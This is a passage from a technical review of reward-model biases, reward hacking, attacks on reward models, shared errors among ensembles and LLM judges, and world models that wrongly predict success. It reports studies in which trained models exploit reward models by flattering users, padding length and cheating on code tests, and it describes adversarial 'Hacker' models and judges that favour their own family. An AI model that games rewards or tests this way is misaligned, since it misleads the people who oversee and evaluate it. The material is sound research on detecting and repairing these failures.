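| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

Starting with 20 topics, Wang and colleagues found 17 candidate biases in a reward model and confirmed 10 of them on new prompts. A typing error in one sampled response led the search to a fault that nobody had thought to look for. The reward model also overrated invented details. When a user asked about an event that had never happened, adding plausible false information raised the score by 2.5 on average, but the judge preferred that version only 16% of the time.

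A description of a feature can save a labeller a great deal of work, because they can decide once that triple spacing, for example, should not earn a higher score and apply that decision to every response that contains it. However, some features are good in one context and bad in another. The same reward model scored lists higher when users asked for a how-to guide but not in general, and many users probably share that preference.

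The search can still miss biases. In a test with planted biases, it was much more likely to propose the right feature when only some of the sampled responses had it. It also found candidates for only seven of the 20 topics. Some of the biases it finds may never matter. For example, a language model that never writes triple spaces cannot learn to exploit a reward model's preference for them. The judge may have its own biases, and *BiasScope* (2026) automates the search for unknown biases in language models that act as judges.

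*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses discovered biases to repair the reward model. It takes a pair of responses that people have judged, adds the suspect feature to the rejected response and leaves the preferred one unchanged. A filter removes pairs in which the preferred response is no longer better.

The automatic label has a firmer basis here than in Adv-RM, because people who preferred one response to another will probably still prefer it after the other gains triple spaces. The label could be wrong if the added feature is an improvement, such as a needed safety warning, so the method depends on correctly identifying which features are irrelevant to quality. After training on these pairs, He and colleagues' reward models did better on separate tests of reward hacking and largely kept their general accuracy.

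### Do repairs hold against new attacks?

Known biases have been hard to remove. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence, despite earlier work on all three. It also found new biases, including a preference for the style of particular language models. *HARVE* (Chen, 2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 matched pairs covering 13 kinds of reward hacking and found severe failures on some kinds. Chen then edited the final scoring layer to make it less sensitive to features associated with hacking, which worked better than fine-tuning.

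*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) measured how well training a reward model against one attack protects it from others. Three of the attacks edited a rejected response until it outscored the chosen one. One made small typing errors, another swapped tokens using the reward model's gradients, and the third swapped in words that fit the context. A fourth attack inserted an unrelated sentence into a good response and succeeded if the score rose. The table shows success rates, with the average number of editing steps in brackets.

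| Reward model's training | Typing errors | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps that fit the context | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93% (98) | 95% (94) | 99% (49) | 2.33% |
| Against typing errors | 67% (256) | 88% (176) | 96% (71) | 1.79% |
| Against gradient-guided swaps | 74% (226) | 68% (258) | 97% (76) | 2.04% |
| Against inserted sentences | 85% (163) | 92% (142) | 98% (74) | 0.03% |
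| Combined methods | 63% (276) | 65% (272) | 97% (83) | 0.03% |

Training against one type of attack only partly protected against others. Training against typing errors cut the success rate of gradient-guided swaps by only seven percentage points, though the attack needed nearly twice as many steps. No training method did much to stop swaps that fit the context, but these also took more steps. The success rates are high partly because Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 steps and tested up to 256 versions per step.

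The partial protection still helped in RLHF. A judge preferred language models trained with the medium-strength combined reward model in 46% of comparisons and those trained with the ordinary reward model in 40% to 43%. The rest were ties.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests Adv-RM against forms of reward hacking less bizarre than missing punctuation. It also introduces ARA, a method that trains a "Hacker" language model to exploit the reward model and an "Auditor" to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal features. During later training, the Auditor reduces the reward for any response that looks like an exploit. The next table gives the paper's results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

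| Training | Flattering answers | Summary length (tokens) | Cheating on code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's exploits | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Adv-RM helped in all three cases, but much of the problem remained. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to biases that its two reward models share. Retraining on the Hacker's responses worked better, so the choice of adversarial examples matters. Using the Auditor during training worked better still.

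The clearest evidence that new exploits replace old ones comes from Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a language model to act as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising, but performance on an outside benchmark peaked and then fell. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

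Every five training steps, the Dynalize method has a language model inspect a sample of responses and describe any bad habit that the reward model seems to encourage. Another model then checks every response and subtracts half a point for each habit it finds from the current list. On the outside benchmark, the counsellor finished at 3.80 with these penalties and 3.37 without them.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They built about 15,000 pairs in which the rejected response showed at least one of the discovered habits and the preferred one showed none, and added them to the original 30,000 or so. A language model trained with the new reward model still exploited it, mostly in different ways. The reward model's test accuracy had barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and did not indicate that the model could still be exploited.

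This result limits what we can conclude from Adv-RM's success after two rounds. Bukharin and colleagues showed that their own attack stopped working, but another search might still have succeeded. Dynalize can respond to new exploits only after the language model has started using them. A designer who needs to catch an exploit before the first harmful response still has to search in advance, and should try several kinds of attack before trusting the repaired model.

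## When generated data repeats the learner's own mistakes

Synthetic queries add evidence about the true reward when a person answers them, because the answer comes from outside the learner even if the learner generated the scene and chose the question. Labels that the learner assigns itself add no such evidence. The main objection to synthetic queries, that a learner that writes its own questions may never get beyond its own assumptions, is therefore correct when the learner also supplies the labels.

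Human labels help only with the cases people are shown, though. The learner's queries may never cover its worst mistake, or its world model may generate trajectories that would not happen. The labeller may also be a related model instead of a person. Even if the labels are good, a collection of unusual cases can give a misleading picture of ordinary ones.

### A blind spot that every model shares

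Suppose a delivery robot's true reward is $x_1 - 5x_2$, where $x_1$ is the number of parcels it delivers and $x_2$ is the number of glass panes it breaks. None of the labelled journeys went near any glass, so $x_2$ was zero in all of them and the labels contain no evidence about the weight on $x_2$.

The designer trains three reward models with regularisation, a penalty that keeps each weight close to zero unless the data support a different value. All three learn the right weight for parcels, and their weights for broken glass are 0.02, −0.01 and 0.01. A query then compares two journeys that deliver the same number of parcels, one of which breaks a pane. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person would prefer the journey with the breakage 0.7% of the time. The table shows what different sets of reward models predict.

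| Reward models | Weights for broken glass | Predicted chance of preferring the breakage | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised | 0.02, −0.01, 0.01 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.00003 |
| With varied random priors | 3, −4, 1 | 0.95, 0.02, 0.73 | 0.57 |
| No input for broken glass | none | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 |

The regularised models are all wrong in the same way, so a search for disagreement between them would not favour this query. Predictive entropy would give it nearly the highest possible score, but would also do so for a comparison of two identical journeys.

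With random priors, as in an epinet, training changes each model's random starting function only where there are labels. None of the labelled examples contain glass, so the models keep their arbitrary weights for it, and their disagreement shows that the labels don't cover it. If the labeller picks the journey without the breakage, the probability of the model with a glass weight of −4 rises from 33% to 76%.

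Random priors don't help if the reward model has no input that registers broken glass. Each model then gives both journeys the same score. A labeller who watches a video of the breakage may object, but the reward model represents both journeys as the same behaviour, so it will treat the difference in labels as noise. The designer has to add the missing input.

ReQueST's reward-maximising queries can still expose the error. Suppose a shortcut through a greenhouse lets the robot deliver two parcels instead of one but breaks one pane. The shortcut's true reward is −3, but the regularised models predict about 2, compared with 1 for the safe route. Such a query would therefore show the shortcut, even though nothing in the models' predictions indicates that glass matters, and the labeller would prefer the safe route. If training penalises the glass weight $w$ by $0.05w^2$ and keeps the parcel weight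 at 1, that one answer moves $w$ from about zero to −2.2, enough to make the robot take the safe route. Ten such answers would move it to −4.1.

### Errors that ensembles agree on

Reward models trained on real human preferences also share errors. Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles of five reward models to pick the best of many candidate summaries. The chosen summary beat an ordinary one 90% of the time when the five models came from separate pretraining runs, and 87.3% of the time when they differed only in fine-tuning. A single reward model averaged 85.3%.

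Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After training with an ensemble, about half of the assistant's responses were lists, and three of the ensemble's five members each had the same effect when used alone. Summaries doubled in length. A summariser trained for factual accuracy learned to leave out numbers.

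Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong way. They suggest that epistemic neural networks may have this problem too, so epinets' good results off-distribution may not carry over to reward hacking.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that scores alone cannot reveal an error that all judges share. Let $q$ be the true quality of a response and $e_j$ the error of judge $j$. For any function $h$ of the response, the judge's score is

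$$q + e_j = (q + h) + (e_j - h).$$

If the true quality were higher by $h$ and every judge's error lower by the same amount, the scores would not change. The delivery robot's reward models would give the same scores whether people hate broken glass or don't care about it.

Low disagreement can even accompany a less reliable ensemble. If $J$ judges have errors with equal variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error and the expected disagreement are

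$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big), \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho).$$

With five judges and independent errors, the error variance of the judges' average is $0.2\sigma^2$ and their disagreement, measured as the variance of their scores around that average, is $0.8\sigma^2$. With a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, the error variance rises to $0.84\sigma^2$, about four times as large, while the disagreement falls to $0.16\sigma^2$, a fifth of what it was.

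This may explain a 2022 result that the paper cites. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found that selecting comparisons by ensemble disagreement did no better than random selection for language reward models, and that estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to error. They suggested this happened because the ensemble's members all came from the same pretrained model.

### Unknown unknowns

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies errors that a model makes with high confidence, which it calls unknown unknowns. It argues that finding them requires answers from an outside oracle, because the model's output doesn't flag them. The method groups cases by similarity and by the model's confidence, then divides its questions to the oracle between groups where it has already found errors and groups it has barely explored.

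Some confident errors are expected. If a classifier makes 100 predictions with 90% confidence, about ten should be wrong, so finding those ten only confirms the stated confidence. Thirty errors would show that the classifier is overconfident. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (Maurer and Bennette, 2018) therefore presents a search for errors beyond the expected number.

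In reward learning, a designer could similarly label some trajectories about which all the reward models agree. One reason to do so comes from materials and drug discovery, where *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) finds that choosing the most uncertain cases may not be valid when a model has to generalise to off-distribution data, because its uncertainty estimates there may not match its actual errors. Grouping by similarity also has a weakness, since it depends on the features the designer uses. If those features omit glass, journeys with and without breakages will end up in the same group.

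### World models that predict success

A world model trained on journeys without glass may show a robot passing through a pane as if it were not there. A labeller will probably notice that, but a wrong ending in a realistic clip is much harder to notice.

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether robot world models can predict failure. They altered successful demonstrations, for example by making the gripper hold an object too loosely or release it too early, and ran the altered actions in a simulator to see which failed. They gave 484 failing sequences to a world model that also predicts how well a task will go. After further training on the standard data, the model still predicted success for 80% of these sequences. It was no better than chance at ranking successful sequences above failing ones.

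Suppose a world model generates a clip in which a robot releases a cup early and the cup still lands safely on the table. The labeller will approve the clip. That label is right for the images but wrong for the action, because releasing a real cup that early would not have the same result. A reward model that scores only images may be unaffected, but a planner that uses the same world model will still predict that the early release works. More human labels on such clips cannot correct this, because the error is in the world model's dynamics.

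*WorldFailBench* (2026) found related faults when it compared seven world models on how policies fail, at which stage of a task, and under which changes to the scene. It found substantial gaps, which can make a policy look ready for use when a small change would cause it to fail. In *stable-worldmodel* (2026), planning success dropped sharply for most models after mild visual changes. Prediction errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped, so they were of little use for predicting failure.

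Better-looking video does not guarantee better predictions. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a video whose frames fit together from one that is consistent with an underlying world. *WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 video models on 300 robot tasks, using a model trained on human ratings to check the clips for physical errors. All 13 did worst on contact, where an object might move before the gripper touches it, and on support, where an object might hover. The three best models avoided such errors in 83% to 86% of clips, and the worst in less than 10%. The models work from an opening image and a written instruction, so the test measures realism but not whether they respond correctly to a robot's actions. Even so, a labeller judging whether a robot will drop something needs the video to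 show contact and support correctly.

### Optimisation against the simulator

ReQueST and most planners search for trajectories with extreme scores, so they may find the world model's errors much more often than random sampling would. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a reversal. If $J$ is a policy's expected return in the real environment and $\hat J$ its return in the world model, the world model is exploitable when there are two policies with

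$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi).$$

The paper proves that when the agent can choose any policy, including ones that change over time, such a reversal always exists unless the policies rank in exactly the same order in the world model as in reality, or all have equal value in one of them. This does not mean that a planner will find the reversed pair or that the wrong policy will be much worse. Under a looser definition of exploitation, the paper also derives a planning horizon within which the agent is safe.

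According to the survey *World Models* (2026), short simulations are a common precaution because they give errors less time to accumulate. If a simulator has a 2% chance of going wrong at each step, 18% of ten-step simulations will contain an error, compared with 64% of fifty-step simulations. But short simulations leave out harms that take longer to develop.

Penalising trajectories on which several dynamics models disagree does not help when the models all make the same mistake. Five models trained on the same successful demonstrations may all wrongly predict that the cup lands safely.

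### Repairing the generator

Xu and colleagues repaired their world models by running altered sequences and adding them to the training data with their actual outcomes, including those that still succeeded. Across four repaired models, the share of the 484 failures that were predicted to succeed fell from 80% to between 30% and 43%. On a physical robot arm, the share of failing sequences whose predicted ending looked like success fell from 90% to 33%.

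The altered demonstrations were useful because they showed different outcomes from the same starting point. With equal numbers of failures, a model trained with them separated success from failure much better than one trained with fresh failures by the robot's own policy. The gap between the values predicted for successful and failing actions was 0.124 with the altered demonstrations and 0.014 with the policy's failures.

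However, the main repaired model wrongly predicted failure for 38% of the successful sequences, up from 31%. A low rate of false optimism can be misleading on its own. On one set of longer tasks, the models predicted success for only 2.5% of failures, but they predicted failure for 99% of successes.

Other groups have looked for failures elsewhere. *WorldGuide* (2026) adds failed attempts by partly trained policies, which often go wrong at the moments that decide a task. *PROWL* (2026) trains a policy in a Minecraft environment to find trajectories that the world model predicts badly, then retrains the world model on them. It keeps the policy close to known behaviour because the policy hacked its reward when this constraint was weak.

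More variety does not always help. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained a world model on data from robots playing autonomously with objects, then used it to predict how often 18 policies would succeed. The predictions correlated with the real success rates at 0.88, while the baseline models captured only a narrow range of failures. Data from people playing with the same equipment gave the worst results and often blurry predictions, perhaps because people moved the robot in ways its policies never would.

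A designer who cannot collect new data can steer the generator towards a failure described in words. *StressDream* (2026) does this with video models for driving and robot manipulation, and finds failures that ordinary generation often misses. The outside information comes from the description, so somebody has to think of the failure first. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that a few more real examples and human preferences would usually be enough if deployment conditions differ only slightly from the recordings.

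### Labels from a related model

Adv-RM, West-of-N and one version of EARS get new labels from models instead of people. If the labelling model has the same faults as the learner, its labels will reinforce those faults.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured whether language models favour responses from their own family. Models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared responses to 194 prompts, and no model judged its own responses. In a naive analysis, the Qwen judge appeared very biased towards its own family and the Yi judge hardly biased at all. Much of that difference arose because Qwen's responses were the best and Yi's the worst.

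Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the responses fixed and compared the judges. Qwen's responses received 62.0% of the Qwen judge's support and 54.4% of the other judges' support, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across all four families. It remained after accounting for human judgements of quality, although the two human annotators agreed on only two thirds of the pairs.

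Familiarity may explain part of the effect. On average, judges gave each token of a response from their own family about twice the probability they gave to tokens from other families. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues caution that this does not prove familiarity is the cause, since good text may also be easier to predict.

Similarity can matter across families too. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, after allowing for chance. Language-model judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions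 of the questions, 51% to 41%.

A judge can also favour a model trained on data generated by the judge itself or by a related model. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found this bias when the data generator and the judge were the same model, when one inherited from the other, and when they belonged to the same family. A pipeline in which one model writes hypothetical cases and a related model labels them could have this problem even if neither model judges its own text.

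Other studies have not found the effect. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used human scores to control for quality and found no significant preference for a judge's own family. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of this kind among its judges. The size of the bias may depend on the models and the task, so designers should measure it for the judges they plan to use. Awuni and colleagues' judges also changed 55% of their verdicts when the two responses swapped places. Asking in both orders reveals these reversals but leaves many pairs without a clear winner.

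### Does a judge from another family help?

*Chain-of-Models* (2026) had a second model check the judgements of a large Qwen model. On questions with a misleading appeal to authority, a check by another copy of Qwen raised accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0%. GPT-4o was a better checker than the Qwen copy for three of the four biases tested.

Adding more families brings much less independence than the number of judges suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth is

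$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could not raise that figure above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Across three datasets, the models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes and the human annotators to 4.0 to 5.8.

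The pattern extends to other tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by a different kind of judge. The problem may persist in newer models, since Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

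A learner can still learn from a different model. Goel and colleagues trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones, and the strong models gained more when the two made different mistakes. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) trains without outside labels and pools the answers of several policies so that the rewards depend less on any one policy's confidence. Pooling reduces the influence of individual policies' mistakes but does not remove mistakes that all the policies share.

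Some pipelines discard cases on which the judges disagree, which can make the problem worse. *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that this filter may remove a case where one judge correctly noticed a safety problem that the others missed. It would be better to send disputed cases to a person.

Errors from machine labels may also be harder to find. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained classifiers to detect hate speech on TikTok. When they were wrong, classifiers trained on human labels had an average confidence of 63% to 70%, compared with 72% to 80% for those trained on labels from one of the language models. In the latter group, between 21% and 39% of errors had a confidence above 90%. A search for uncertain cases would miss most of these high-confidence errors.

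### Samples chosen for their difficulty

Active learning deliberately collects unusual cases, so accuracy on them is a poor guide to overall accuracy. Suppose a reward model misjudges 5% of 90,000 ordinary clips and 50% of 10,000 unfamiliar ones. Its error rate over all 100,000 clips is 9.5%. If an active learner labels 50 clips of each kind, the expected error rate on those 100 clips is 27.5%.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, correct this by giving less weight to clips that the learner was more likely to choose. For a pool of $N$ items and a total of $M$ labels, let $q_m$ be the probability with which the learner chose its $m$-th item. That item's weight is

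$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right).$$

If the learner chooses at random, every weight is 1. In the example, half of the probability goes to the unfamiliar clips, which make up a tenth of the pool. Each of them gets a weight of about 0.2 and each ordinary clip about 1.8. The weighted estimate is

$$\frac{50 \times 0.05 \times 1.8 + 50 \times 0.5 \times 0.2}{100} = 9.5\%.$$

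The correction works fully only if every item has some chance of selection. A learner that always picks the most uncertain clip gives all the others a probability of zero, and no weight can make up for clips it could never have chosen. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking at random some of the time, or turning the uncertainty scores into selection probabilities.

The weights are useful for measuring error, but they don't always improve training. They helped a simple linear model, which has to compromise between ordinary and unusual cases. With neural networks, they made little difference or slightly worsened the results. A flexible network tends to fit its training data too closely, which makes its error look too low, while a set of hard cases makes the error look too high. These biases partly cancel, so removing only one can make the network's results worse.

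Synthesised queries make the correction harder to use. A trajectory that ReQueST builds by following gradients has no known selection probability and may not correspond to anything in the pool. Farquhar and colleagues also note that the correction matters less when the training data do not represent the test conditions. That mismatch is the usual reason for synthesising queries. A designer can still train on the synthetic labels, but should estimate accuracy on separate cases drawn at random.

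Difficult cases may also lead labellers to make more mistakes. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, distinguishes two ways such cases could cause harm. The learner may collect a higher share of wrong labels because it asks about ambiguous cases, or the same number of wrong labels may do more damage because they lie close to the decision boundary. Asking a second person would help with the first problem, while the second would be a reason to change how the learner chooses its questions.

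### What has to come from outside

A remedy for these problems has to add something that the learner's data and models do not already contain.

| Remedy | What it adds | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty queries | Labels on cases that the reward models had no reason to doubt | Differences that the measure of novelty ignores |
| Random queries | Labels on cases chosen without regard to any score | Rare events |
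| Cases written or acted out by people | Knowledge of what can go wrong | Harms that nobody thinks of |
| Independently trained models | Different training data and different mistakes | Errors that most models share |
| Altered actions, carried out for real | The true outcome | Actions too dangerous to try |
| A random test set from deployment | An estimate of the overall error rate | Events too rare to appear in the sample |

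Novelty queries and random queries both come from the same generator, so they can only show what it can depict. Random queries are also slow to find rare events. If one generated clip in 1,000 shows broken glass, a labeller has to watch about 700 random clips for an even chance of seeing one. A person or a language model asked what could go wrong on a delivery may suggest broken glass immediately. Either could then name the missing feature or write the case, though a simulator would still have to depict it correctly.

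A random test set does not depend on anyone's idea of what might go wrong. If a reward model makes no mistakes on 300 randomly drawn cases, the designer can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. The cases have to come from the conditions in which the system will operate. For example, the three regularised reward models would get a perfect score on test journeys that never pass any glass.

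The test labels also have to come from outside. When Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their language models with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, they saw less reward hacking than when they used a separate language model as the judge. A separate model may also be unreliable, however. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* compared two outside judges from different model families and found that the correlation between their rankings was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, but a designer who wants to know which responses people prefer on open-ended prompts still has to ask people.
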